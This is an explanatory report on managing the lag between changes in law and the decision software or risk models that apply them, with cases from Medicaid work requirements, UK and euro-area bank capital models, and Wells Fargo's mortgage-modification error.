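Rollback, returning to the previous version after a failure, is also harder when the law has changed. The previous version applies the old law, so going back to it may fix the software error but make decisions legally wrong. If the change was an optional relaxation of the rules, the old version is still lawful and rollback is safe. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends having a plan for this situation to alert decision-makers, switch off the affected parts of the system and have trained officers decide cases by hand.

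An agency should work out in advance whether it has enough officers to replace the system. If the system decides 2,000 cases a day and an officer can decide 20, the agency would need 100 officers. It may be more realistic to let the system continue with approvals and send only the refusals to officers. If 10% of cases are refusals, ten officers would be enough.

Rolling back the software doesn't reverse the decisions it has already made. The system needs to record its version number with each decision so that staff can find the people affected.

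### Medicaid's deadline

CMS issued initial guidance on the work requirement on 8 December 2025 and a detailed rule on 1 June 2026, according to the advocacy group Families USA (2026). States then had seven months to turn the full rule into working software. In April, *Survey Offers Early Look at States' Differing Approaches* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, had found that states were already short of time and money and were waiting for delayed federal guidance.

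One unsettled question was whether people could simply declare that they met the Medicaid work requirement. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) reports that 29 of the 43 affected states, counting the District of Columbia, planned to accept such declarations and only five said they did not want to. The centre argued in May that CMS would violate the statute if it made the 29 states verify them. Without an official answer, a tester could not specify the expected result for someone who declared 80 hours but had no documents.

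The work is expensive. Nebraska's documents put contractor costs at $8.2 million over two years for its Medicaid changes, including the work requirement, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). Nebraska owns its eligibility system, which its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, gave as one reason it could move early, according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*. Most other states outsource theirs, often under contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. CMS told states that technology companies had pledged more than $600 million in free or discounted products and services, though the value of a discount depends on what the companies would otherwise have charged.

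The exemptions are hard to automate because states often lack the data. At the end of October, Missouri had no way to check automatically whether a medical condition prevented someone from working, and Louisiana did not know how to verify school enrolment, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *States Not Ready for Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). Software for these states needs at least three answers: exempt, not exempt and unknown. If a programmer treats an empty field as "not exempt", the system will remove sick people from Medicaid because the state has no record of their illness. CMS has urged states to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information.

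Nebraska became the first state to enforce the Medicaid work requirement on 1 May 2026. Montana, Arkansas and Iowa also planned early starts, according to the National Council for Mental Wellbeing (2026). Gonshorowski said Nebraska could use income and healthcare data to check 74% of people automatically (Becker's Payer Issues, *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*). The requirement applies to about 70,000 adults, so at that rate roughly 18,000 would have to supply information themselves.

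Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old Nebraskan, had recently learned that he had kidney cancer when a hospital told him he was no longer insured. According to NPR, he said a call centre then told him he hadn't met his work requirement. He cancelled a CT scan and other tests. McCreary also has diabetes and a chronic lung disease, and the medical exemption seems meant for people in his position. His case shows what can happen when a state enforces a requirement before it can reliably recognise who is exempt, though it doesn't prove that software removed him automatically. Clinics and advocacy groups attribute many of Nebraska's problems to poor training and too few staff.

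A state spokesperson called the rollout "very successful". State data show that 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion, and that 93% of existing enrollees kept their coverage. If the remaining 7% is typical, about 4,900 of the 70,000 will lose coverage. These figures do not show how many of those people were working or exempt, which is needed to judge the system. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) attributes the losses to paperwork. Other states could do worse, since the Georgetown centre considered Nebraska unusually generous in initially accepting people's own declarations.

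On 13 November, seven weeks before the deadline, CMS gave states the option of a trial period. Until 30 June 2027, they may assess people against the requirement without refusing or removing anyone solely for failing it. States have until 11 December to decide whether to use this option. Families USA's *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* describes a similar "soft launch", in which a state runs the system for a while before it ends anyone's coverage. By 20 November, four states, including Connecticut and California, had said they planned to delay enforcement (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*).

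A state that uses the trial period well could measure its wrongful refusals before they harm anyone. Suppose its software marks 10,000 people as failing, and staff contact a random 400 of them and find that 240 are working or exempt. About 60% of the refusals would have been wrong, give or take 5 percentage points. The state could then fix the data matching or the letters and measure again. The trial may exaggerate the problem, because people are more likely to ignore a letter when their coverage is not yet at risk. Medicaid also keeps paying during the trial for people whom the law would exclude. A state that enforces from January will save that money but will learn about many of its mistakes from people who have already lost coverage.

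States may also need to reverse the change. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have said they will vote to repeal the Medicaid changes within their first 100 hours, although President Trump could veto the bill. If repeal succeeded, a state that had stored the requirement as a dated rule could switch it off by entering an end date. It would also have to check whether the repeal was retroactive, because people it had refused since January might then be entitled to coverage.

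## Changes that need a regulator's approval

Some organisations need a regulator's approval before they can release a change, even one they have already tested. Approval is meant to keep bad models out of use, but the organisation keeps using the old model while it waits, sometimes after it and the regulator have agreed that the model is out of date. The best-documented cases concern the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need.

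These models estimate how much a bank could lose on its lending, but do not approve loans. The estimates determine how much of its own money, or capital, the bank must have to absorb losses. The bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. It needs capital of at least 8% of that total, plus buffers. For example, a £100,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 10% counts as £10,000 and needs at least £800 of capital.

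The models still affect pricing and lending. According to *Pillar 3 Disclosures 2026* (2026), Clydesdale Bank, which also traded as Virgin Money, needed capital worth 16.1% of its risk-weighted assets, including buffers. At that rate, raising the risk weight on the £100,000 mortgage from 10% to 20% requires another £1,610 of capital. If capital costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than deposits, it has to earn about £130 more a year on the loan, or 0.13 percentage points more interest.

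Lenders and their regulator disagreed about the effects of a proposed minimum on mortgage risk weights. *Internal Ratings Based UK mortgage risk weights* (2021), from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), reports that seven of ten respondents feared the minimum would make the safest mortgages more expensive or scarcer. The PRA thought this unlikely to happen to any significant degree. For some large lenders, the risk weight may make no difference because a separate rule, the leverage ratio, sets a minimum level of capital based on total lending, regardless of risk.

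### Britain's hybrid mortgage models

In 2014 a Bank of England stress test showed that risk weights on some banks' mortgages could rise sharply in a recession. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated and, in *Residential mortgage risk weights* (2016), described faults in the two usual model designs. A "point-in-time" model moves borrowers into riskier grades as the economy weakens, so the bank's capital requirement is too low in a boom and too high in a slump. A "through-the-cycle" model keeps each borrower's estimate close to a long-run average. It uses few inputs and can't distinguish well between the effects of a recession and those of the bank's own careless lending. The PRA asked for "hybrid" models, which respond only partly to the economy.

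The hard part is working out the long-run average default rate for each grade of borrower. The average has to cover conditions like those of the early 1990s recession, but few lenders have detailed records from that time, so most reconstruct the missing figures from industry data. Suppose defaults across the loan book rose from 1% to 3% in that recession. A lender could assume that its model would have moved the struggling borrowers into riskier grades, which would leave the default rate within each grade almost unchanged and its capital requirement low. The PRA's *Residential mortgage risk weights* (2017) lets lenders explain at most 30% of the increase this way, so they must attribute at least 70%, or 1.4 of the 2 percentage points, to higher default rates within grades.

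The PRA first wanted lenders to submit their models by May 2018 and meet the new standard by the end of March 2019, which left ten months for review. It expected most lenders to recalibrate existing models instead of building new ones. After lenders objected to the timetable, the PRA moved the deadline to the end of 2020, then postponed it again because of Covid-19 (PRA, 2020).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
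| July 2016 | The PRA proposes hybrid models, with a deadline of March 2019 |
| June 2017 | The PRA settles the policy and moves the deadline to the end of 2020 |
| March 2020 | The PRA moves the deadline to 1 January 2022 |
| 1 January 2022 | The new standard applies |
| Late 2024 | The PRA approves Nationwide's own mortgage models |
| April 2026 | All but one of the building societies with internal models still await final approval |

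From January 2022, the PRA required lenders still using old models to add an overlay that raised their capital figures to the level they expected from their new models, according to Principality's *Pillar III Disclosures 2025* (2025). Principality, a Welsh building society, was still using its overlay at the end of 2025 while it waited for the PRA's decision on its new model.

On the same day, the PRA also introduced a minimum average risk weight of 10% for lenders with approved mortgage models. The average from lenders' models had fallen from about 13% in 2014 to just under 10%, according to the PRA's *Internal Ratings Based UK mortgage risk weights* (2020), and individual lenders ranged from about 4% to 17%. Lenders without approved models had to use at least 35%. The PRA dropped a plan for a 7% minimum on each loan after lenders sent data showing that it would affect more of them than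 expected.

NatWest's risk-weighted assets rose by £14.8 billion overnight, which requires about £1.2 billion of capital at the 8% minimum (*PRA’s model clampdown costs NatWest 157bp of CET1 ratio*). Credit risk charges at Nationwide, which lends mostly on homes, rose by 89%, the most of any large UK lender (*Nationwide’s IRB charges up 89% on PRA’s parameter curbs*). Both figures cover several changes made that day, so they overstate the effect of the hybrid policy alone.

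An overlay of this kind closes much of the gap between the old model and the new standard if the lender estimates it well. But it won't correct an old model that doesn't separate the effects of careless lending from those of a weak economy.

More than four years after the standard took effect, all but one of the building societies with internal models were still awaiting final approval of their hybrid versions, according to *Getting the balance right*, a response from the Building Societies Association (Doubleday, 2026). The exception is probably Nationwide, whose own models received approval in late 2024, according to City AM's *Nationwide income soars on consumer lending boost*. That was almost three years after the standard took effect. The models at Virgin Money, which Nationwide had bought, were still unapproved when Nationwide reported its results in May 2026.

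Doubleday adds that societies hold extra capital because they don't know how much they will need under the final models. If a society needs capital of 15% of its risk-weighted assets and its mortgages have a 20% risk weight, each £1 million of extra capital could have supported about £33 million of mortgage lending. The association was arguing for lower requirements, and its members also keep a surplus for other reasons, since they find it harder than banks to raise new capital. Still, a cautious lender that can't predict its regulator's decision will probably lend less than it could.

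### Why the approvals took so long

In *Residential mortgages* (2025), the PRA accepted part of the blame. It acknowledged that missing data from the early 1990s had made its policy complex, and that lenders found it hard to measure how strongly their models respond to the economy. Many of the models they submitted responded more strongly than the PRA had expected. But the PRA also found that some lenders had invested too little in staff and data, prioritised other projects, or paid too little attention to its comments on earlier versions.

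Lenders report long waits for regulators to respond. In a May 2026 article for UK Finance, Vivian Lagan of the consultancy Grant Thornton reported that 78% of survey respondents said approval had taken more than 18 months. A third had waited over two years for feedback, and a third were unsure what to do once they got it. The sample was small (the percentages would fit nine firms), and Grant Thornton advises on model risk. The uncertainty is more worrying than the delay, because a quicker review won't help a lender that can't understand the regulator's comments.

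The PRA has since introduced a faster process for applications that lenders submit or resubmit from 1 January 2026. Under the process described in the PRA's *Internal Ratings Based (IRB) model permissions*, the lender agrees a submission slot with its supervisor, and the PRA checks within four weeks that the application is complete. The PRA then aims to decide within six months, but may stop the clock while it waits for further information. With two pauses of two months each, the process would take about eleven months and the PRA would still meet its target.

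Applications already in progress stay under the old process unless the lender resubmits them. A complete application submitted on 1 January should have had an answer by about the end of July, if the review period was never paused. A society that had already waited two years had to choose between keeping its place in the old queue and starting again in the new one.

The standard may change again. In 2025 the PRA asked whether it should raise the 30% cap, perhaps to 50%, or abolish it, though it saw a good case for leaving it unchanged. It also asked whether lenders could start from data on the 2007–2009 financial crisis, which they are more likely to have. Mortgage defaults at the peak of that crisis were less than half those of the early 1990s, so the PRA would require an upward adjustment. Any such change would be optional, and lenders could keep models that meet the current policy. But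 a society that has not finished its model now has a reason to wait in case an easier method becomes available.

New international capital rules also take effect in the UK on 1 January 2027. A model approved after that date will go live under different rules from those its designers started with.

### The euro area starts checking afterwards

Euro-area banks faced a similar wait. A bank that wanted to make a material change, meaning one large enough to need approval, applied to the European Central Bank (ECB), which typically sent inspectors to examine the new model. Until the ECB decided, the bank used the old model for its official figures and maintained the new one alongside it. The ECB carried out 74 of these on-site investigations in 2025, according to ECB (2026). Requests for first approvals or material changes prompted more than 90% of them.

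Some of those requests came from banks trying to correct faults that the ECB itself had found. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes the detailed standards, conceded in EBA (2026) that the number of applications had led to long approval times and delayed banks' efforts to fix deficiencies. Some faulty models therefore stayed in use while banks waited for approval to correct them.

Permanent TSB, an Irish bank, had a shorter wait. It submitted new mortgage models to the Central Bank of Ireland in May 2025 and could use them from 30 January 2026, according to AJ Bell's *Permanent TSB raises ROTE targets after IRB mortgage model approval*. The models cut the average risk weight on its home loans from 36.4% to 32.8%.

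Since 1 October 2026, euro-area banks have been able to introduce most material changes to their credit risk models shortly after submitting a complete application. The bank's control function, which is separate from the team that built the model, must first credibly confirm that the new version meets the rules and that the bank is ready to use it. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still insist on an inspection before the bank introduces the change. Otherwise, it chooses which models to inspect based on risk. For example, it may inspect a model whose results differ sharply from those of similar banks.

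The EBA has also narrowed the definition of a material change. Its revised standard relies more on numerical thresholds for how much a change affects the results. Regardless of these thresholds, a change remains material if the bank redevelops a model, re-estimates its risk parameters or significantly alters its definition of default. The bank normally only has to notify its supervisor of routine maintenance, unless the effect exceeds a threshold. The EBA sent this standard to the European Commission as a draft on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026).

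This should shorten the queue for approval, but changes prompted by new law will often still need it. For example, when a regulator redefines default, a bank has to change its definition and usually re-estimate its model, and either step can make the change material. Numerical thresholds also give banks an incentive to split one large change into several small ones, so supervisors need to add related changes together.

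To reduce the work, the ECB also encourages banks to switch from internal models to the standard risk weights for portfolios that are small or have little data. The regulator keeps those weights up to date for all banks.

### How the 98% floor works

A bank could abuse quick approval by introducing a model that wrongly cuts its capital requirement. The ECB therefore limits the benefit until its inspectors have examined the model. For a material change, the risk weight that counts is

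max(new risk weight, 0.98 × current risk weight)

Take a €10 billion portfolio with a current risk weight of 20%, which needs €160 million of capital at the 8% minimum:

| Risk weight from the new model | Risk weight that counts | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 19.6% | €156.8 million |
| 19.8% | 19.8% | €158.4 million |
| 23% | 23% | €184 million |

In the first row, the new model would save the bank €24 million, but the floor limits the saving to €3.2 million until an inspection. In the third row, the floor has no effect, and the bank must provide the extra €24 million at once. When a bank extends a model to new kinds of loan, the floor is 100% of the current risk weight, so the bank saves nothing before the inspection.

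The reform removes the delay in using a better model, but does not necessarily lower a bank's capital requirement any sooner. Under the new process, Permanent TSB might have started using its changed models in the summer of 2025. However, a floor on its whole mortgage book would have kept the average risk weight at about 35.7% until inspectors had visited, so the bank could have waited just as long for most of the reduction in its capital requirement.

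The floor may also become outdated. If the ECB fixes it at 19.6% and the bank then stops making its riskiest loans, the bank would still need capital for its earlier, riskier portfolio. Recalculating the floor for the new portfolio would mean running the old model again, and one purpose of the reform was to let banks stop maintaining two models.

### What checking afterwards can miss

Because of the floor, there is a strong case for checking afterwards when a new model lowers capital. If the 17% estimate is wrong and the old 20% was right, the bank is short by only 0.4 percentage points, or €3.2 million on the €10 billion portfolio. In return, it can use a model that may rank borrowers better, and inspectors can focus on the models that look most doubtful.

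The floor protects less well against a model that raises capital by too little. Suppose a new rule means that a portfolio with a 10% risk weight should have 16%, and the bank's new model produces 12%. The floor is 9.8%, so it doesn't affect the result. The risk weight is 4 percentage points too low, which leaves the bank €32 million short of capital on €10 billion of loans. The shortfall would be €48 million if the bank left the old model unadjusted until an inspection. An overlay set at 16% would remove the shortfall, but somebody has to know that 16% is the right figure.

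A bank's own estimate of its overlay can be far too low. Virgin Money's Clydesdale Bank reports that feedback from the regulator during its application led it to increase its overlay by £3.0 billion, to £3.9 billion of risk-weighted assets. At the bank's 16.1% capital requirement, the increase requires about £480 million more capital. A floor based on the old risk weights would not have captured this increase, because the bank's overlay was already raising those weights.

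This is good evidence for having an outsider examine the model, but it doesn't show that the examination must come before the bank uses it. The increase came in the financial year that began in April 2025, more than three years after the standard took effect. Until then, the overlay had been less than a quarter of its later size. An early inspection of a model already in use might have found the shortfall sooner than a slow review before approval.

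A floor on the portfolio's average risk weight also doesn't prevent errors that cancel out. Suppose the old model gave every mortgage a risk weight of 20%, while the new one gives half of them 10% and the other half 30%. The average is still 20%, so the floor has no effect. If the new ranking is wrong, the bank will charge too little for loans that only look safe and attract more of them. By the time inspectors arrive, it may have thousands of underpriced mortgages that it can't reprice until their fixed terms end. The PRA requires capital models to play an essential role in a lender's decisions, so such errors are more likely to affect its lending.

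Much therefore depends on the bank's control function. The ECB cites its review of internal models between 2016 and 2021, and a separate EBA repair programme, as evidence that these functions have improved. But their staff work for a bank that may save money if they approve a model. A bank that wants a lower capital requirement will press for an inspection, because only an inspection can remove the floor. A bank whose model raises the requirement by too little has no reason to ask for one, so the ECB has to find it by comparing its results with those of other banks.

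If a legal change has a fixed date and the supervisor sets an interim minimum based on the new standard, checking afterwards is usually better. Checking first is easier to justify when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a model that also sets the price of long-term loans.

### Planning changes in advance

The EU AI Act classes software that scores loan applicants as high-risk. Its recitals exclude models that calculate banks' capital from this class. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider does this itself, without needing a regulator's approval.

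The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in advance in its technical documents do not count.

Suppose a lender documents a plan for its model to keep learning from new repayments, with the same inputs and fixed limits on its error rates. Updates within those limits need no new assessment. Using the model's score to choose tenants for rental flats would change the system's purpose, so the lender would need a new assessment. If a new law bans one of the inputs, it is harder to tell whether a new assessment is needed. The lender probably did not plan for the ban, so it has to judge whether rebuilding the model affects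 its compliance with the Act.

The Act originally applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and member states backed a new date of 2 December 2027. For most systems already in use when the duties begin, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. This spares lenders a rush of paperwork but also gives them a reason to delay rebuilding old models.

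The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for the device. For AI software, the FDA asks the maker to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

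A plan for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. The plan would not cover extending the software to detect tumours.

Bank supervisors could adapt this idea for changes in the law. Before the next definition of default is known, a bank could agree with its supervisor how it would relabel old loans (including those it keeps for testing), refit the model and test it. They could also agree how far the average risk weight may move before the supervisor must review the result. When the new definition arrived, the supervisor would need to check only how the bank had applied the agreed method.

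## Governing the lag and repairing past decisions

An organisation may know exactly what is wrong with its software and still need months to build, test and get approval for the correction. Until then, the software keeps deciding cases unless someone stops it. The organisation has to choose whether to let it continue, and afterwards has to find the people who received wrong decisions.

### An owner, a record and a limit

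The executive in charge of the decisions, such as a bank's head of lending, is the best owner for a lag. That person can stop the decisions or pay for staff to check them by hand, and the model's developers can do neither. But the owner may miss sales targets if decisions stop, so the compliance department should check the owner's figures and be free to take a disagreement straight to the board.

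Many UK banks already have people in similar roles. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), a bank that calculates its capital with its own models should make a named senior manager responsible for overall model risk. Every model should also have an owner who monitors its performance. A model can perform well under an outdated rule, so the bank would have to explicitly add managing the lag to these people's duties.

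Each open mismatch needs an entry in a register. In this example, a new law requires a lender to count disability benefits as income from 1 March, but its software leaves them out:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Count disability benefits as income, from 1 March |
| What the software does | Leaves them out |
| Owner | Head of personal lending |
| Effect | About 80 wrong refusals a month |
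| Interim measure | From 1 April, underwriters check refused applicants whose records show these benefits |
| Corrected version due | 1 January |
| Limit | After 100 wrong refusals or three months, the board decides whether refusals may continue |
| Repair | Staff keep a list of everyone refused since 1 March |

The lag starts on 1 March even if nobody notices the mismatch until June. If the lag started when someone noticed, a team that found its mistakes late would appear to fix them quickly.

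A limit in months is easy to monitor, but it is the same whether a mismatch affects two people or 2,000. Adding a limit on the number of people affected corrects for this, while the time limit catches small mismatches that would otherwise stay open for years. Reaching either limit passes the decision to someone more senior, but the lender must obey the law even before then. When a change only allows a lender to relax its rules, the time limit can be longer, but somebody should still have to explain a delay like the one that followed the end of the Bank of England's affordability test.

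### Estimating how many people a lag affects

A simple formula gives the number of wrong decisions:

exposure = decisions a month × share wrong under the new rule × months

The lender makes 2,000 decisions a month and gets 4% of them wrong. If the correction takes ten months, the exposure is 2,000 × 0.04 × 10, or 800 people. (The number of people will be slightly lower if some of them apply twice.)

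The share is usually the least certain figure. If staff decide 200 recent cases by hand under the new rule and find eight errors, the best estimate is 4%, but the true share could easily be between 2% and 8%, so the exposure could be as low as 400 or as high as 1,600. Checking more cases is worthwhile if the answer would change what the lender does.

The formula lets the owner compare the options. Assume that the lender noticed the mismatch on the first day, that a review takes a month to set up, and that a pause takes a week. The old application form did not ask about disability benefits, so underwriters can identify only 60 of the 80 people wrongly refused each month.

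| Option | Wrong refusals in ten months | Cost in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 800 | None |
| Underwriters review likely cases | 260 | 1,800 files to check, at 200 a month |
| Pause all decisions | 20 | 19,500 applicants get no answer |

The review is the best choice here because about three in ten checks would prevent a wrong refusal, whereas a pause would delay 1,920 correct decisions a month to prevent 80 wrong ones. The choice depends largely on what happens to people while they wait for a decision. For a system that cancels benefits, a pause can be better because people keep their payments in the meantime, as they did in Australia.

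Any of these measures helps less if the owner notices the mismatch late. After four months, 320 people have already received the wrong answer, and an interim measure can help only the other 480.

### When to pause

The number of people affected can be a misleading measure of how serious an error is. If a lender overcharges 800 people by £5 each, it can refund the £4,000 with interest and leave nobody much worse off. It is more serious if eight people wrongly lose their homes. In a case about wrongful foreclosures by the American bank Wells Fargo, the borrowers' expert estimated the losses of a group of about 505 people at up to $50 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022). That averages up to about $99,000 each, but compensation does not return a home that someone else has bought.

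Some harm also becomes harder to undo with time. A lender can invite a refused applicant back a week later, but after a year that person may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. It often makes sense to pause only the step that is hard to reverse. A bank that doubts its software for assessing struggling borrowers could keep assessing them but postpone foreclosure sales.

Managers often have to choose before their lawyers are sure that there is a mismatch. Let p be the chance that the lawyers confirm it, s the share of decisions that would then be wrong, H the harm from a wrong decision, and D the cost of delaying one case. Pausing is worthwhile if

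p × s × H > D

With p = 50%, s = 4% and H = $99,000, the left side is $1,980. If a borrower owes $200,000 at 6% interest, a month's delay costs about $1,000 in interest, so the bank could justify pausing for nearly two months. That is enough time to get legal advice but probably not to rebuild the software. If staff could identify the quarter of cases that contained all the likely errors, s would rise to 16% in that group and the bank could justify pausing those sales for almost eight months.

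This calculation applies only while the law is in doubt. Once the lawyers confirm that a type of decision is unlawful, the organisation has to stop making it, even if stopping is expensive.

### What bank regulators expect

On 17 April 2026 the three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models, with the shorter SR 26-2. Its list of changes to monitor does not include changes in law. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, and it excludes deterministic rules, generative AI and agentic AI (which can carry out tasks with some independence). The lender's faulty rule about disability benefits would probably fall outside that definition, as would many other rules that engineers write to carry out a law.

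SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", which may help to explain why law is missing from the list of changes to monitor. A lender that wrongly refuses 80 people a month loses little money unless somebody sues. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority includes breaches of law in its definition, but its list of changes to monitor is almost identical to the American one and also leaves out law.

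US regulators narrowed their guidance because banks had spent heavily on complying with the old version and feedback suggested that people were applying it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The old guidance was aimed mainly at banks with at least $1 billion in assets, and the new one at those with more than $30 billion. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, explains that the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are too new and changing too fast. The regulators planned to ask banks how they use AI. Such a request imposes no new rules, as The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* points out, but can help regulators decide whether to act.

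These are reasonable arguments against a long checklist, and banks have compliance departments to follow the law. But the compliance department may assume the model team is checking the software, while the model team no longer counts the rule as a model. Orrick notes that the new guidance also drops detailed passages on checking code and on analysing cases where staff overrode a model. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring as well, including an appendix on compliance.

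SR 26-2 is not itself enforceable, but a footnote preserves regulators' power to act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. A bank could therefore still face action over unlawful decisions made by outdated software.

Banks generally validate a model before first using it, by having someone check independently that it works as intended. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model sooner, provided the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds suitable controls. This exception could shorten the lag after a change in law. If a law took effect in six weeks and validation took ten, a lender could start using the new model on time and have underwriters confirm every refusal for the remaining four weeks. That is probably better than continuing to use an old model it knows to be unlawful.

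Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), chose a much wider scope. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, defines a model as an application of theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions, or of statistical techniques, that turns input data into results. The definition explicitly includes AI. Some of those consulted wanted a narrower definition, but OSFI replied in the letter published with the guideline that it had left the definition "intentionally broad" and that the guideline's principles do not depend on the type of algorithm. Institutions can apply lighter controls to models that carry less risk.

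| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Rule-based software | Mostly outside | Banks should consider including complex rules that matter to business decisions | The definition is broad enough to cover many rules |
| Generative AI | Outside | No exclusion | Inside |
| Law on the list of changes to monitor | No | No | No, but regulatory change is a reason to retire a model |
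| Use before validation | In urgent cases, with controls | As a temporary exception, with adjustments and senior managers' support | For limited and specific uses, under an exceptions policy |
| Status | Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it | Supervisory expectations, with a self-assessment at least once a year | Supervisory expectations, in proportion to risk |

The Canadian guideline fits this problem best because it covers the widest range of software, but it does not list a new law among the events that should prompt a model review. A bank in any of the three countries could follow the guidance closely and still miss a legal change. It can fix this with little effort by adding law and internal policy to its monitoring list, and by keeping rules and language models in the same inventory as its statistical models.

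### Wells Fargo's fee calculation

In 2009 the US Treasury started a programme to help struggling homeowners keep their homes. It paid mortgage companies $1,000 for each loan they permanently modified, for example by lowering the monthly payments. Companies that joined had to follow the Treasury's rules on who qualified. According to a complaint summarised in Shaak's *Class Action Lawsuit Argues Wells Fargo Needs to Do More for Consumers*, Wells Fargo wrote its own software to apply those rules instead of using a tool developed by Fannie Mae.

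The assessment included attorneys' fees, which the programme capped. Borrowers who sued the bank alleged that the software added the cap to the actual fees instead of using it as a maximum. For example, with a fee of $1,200 and a cap of $2,000, it would have entered $3,200 instead of $1,200. The inflated figure made some borrowers appear not to qualify.

None of the accounts of the case mentions a change in the rule, so this appears to have been an encoding error (a mistake in translating an existing rule into software) rather than a lag. The bank still had to decide whether to carry on and how to find the people affected, as it would have with a lag.

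Wells Fargo learned of the problem in late 2013, according to CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). The bank concluded that the error had not affected anyone's chances of a modification, but tried to correct the calculation anyway. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction had not worked. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying these findings. If the wrong outcomes were spread evenly over the years, more than half came after the bank knew about the error. The true share may be lower, because more homeowners were probably seeking help in the years just after the financial crisis.

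The bank could have tested its conclusion in 2013 by recalculating a sample of refusals with the correct fee. It had another reason to check in 2016, when the OCC penalised it over mortgage failings that included a different error in a loan decision tool. That error had led to about 184 wrong refusals, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

The number of people affected kept rising. Fortune's *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes* (2018) gave the bank's first public estimate, which covered errors from 2010 to 2015. Three months later, *A Wells Fargo Error Led to 545 Mistaken Home Foreclosures* (Reints, 2018) reported a higher figure, covering 15 March 2010 to 30 April 2018. Lawsuits then identified more people. The later figures come from the court's order, the CFPB's order and the *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval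 of Class Action Settlement* (2021), which lawyers filed for Ethan Ryder and other borrowers whose homes Wells Fargo had not itself foreclosed on.

| Date | People or accounts |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | About 625 wrong refusals, of which about 400 ended in foreclosure |
| November 2018 | 870 wrong refusals, of which about 545 ended in foreclosure |
| October 2020 | 505 borrowers in a settlement for people who lost their homes |
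| Late 2020 | 741 more borrowers who lost their homes |
| October 2020 to March 2021 | More than 1,000 additional borrowers in the Ryder case |
| December 2022 | About 3,200 accounts with wrong outcomes |

The longer period explains at least part of the rise in November 2018. The jump in late 2020 is more troubling, because the bank had already settled with what seemed to be the full group but had missed more people than it had found.

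The first settlement was worth $18.5 million and the second, which covered the additional group, was worth $21.9 million, both including legal fees. The Ryder motion proposed another $12 million for about 1,830 borrowers. By December 2022, the bank was providing about $77.2 million to the 3,200 accounts, according to the CFPB. That was nearly ten times the $8 million it had set aside in August 2018.

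### Finding the people affected

To repair a past decision, staff need a record of how the software reached it. For each case, the organisation should keep the inputs as they stood on the day of the decision, the version of the model and rules, the threshold, any overlays, and the result. An applicant's present income does not show whether a refusal last March was correct. If a language model was used, the organisation should also keep the instructions and legal text the model received. Canadian institutions will have to record the version of each model in their inventory and keep retired models for a time, which will help them rerun old cases only if they have also kept the inputs.

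Staff then rerun every case from the affected period under the rule that should have applied. They should include cases already judged unaffected, since that judgement may be wrong. Some people may have benefited from the error. If the lender approved a loan it should have refused, demanding immediate repayment could do more harm than the loan itself, so offering easier terms is usually better.

A rerun will miss people if the old records lack a necessary fact. In the disability benefits example, it finds only 600 of the 800 people wrongly refused. The lender can detect this gap by checking a second source. Suppose its complaints files reveal 40 people it wrongly refused, and only 30 of them are on the list from the rerun. The list probably contains about three-quarters of the people affected, so the total is about 800 (600 ÷ 0.75). With only 40 complaints this is a rough estimate, and it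 will be too low if the people missing from the list are also less likely to complain. But it is reason enough for the lender to write to all the applicants it refused and ask whether they received benefits.

People who never applied are harder to find. They may have read on the lender's website that benefits do not count, or an online eligibility checker may have turned them away. Suppose recipients of disability benefits make up 18% of applicants at lenders that updated on time but only 15% at this one, or 300 of its 2,000 applicants a month. If the other 1,700 stayed the same, the lender would need about 373 recipients to reach 18%, so about 73 people a month may be missing, though the difference could have other causes. The lender may be able to identify a few of them from the eligibility checker's logs, and can reach others through advertisements and benefits advisers.

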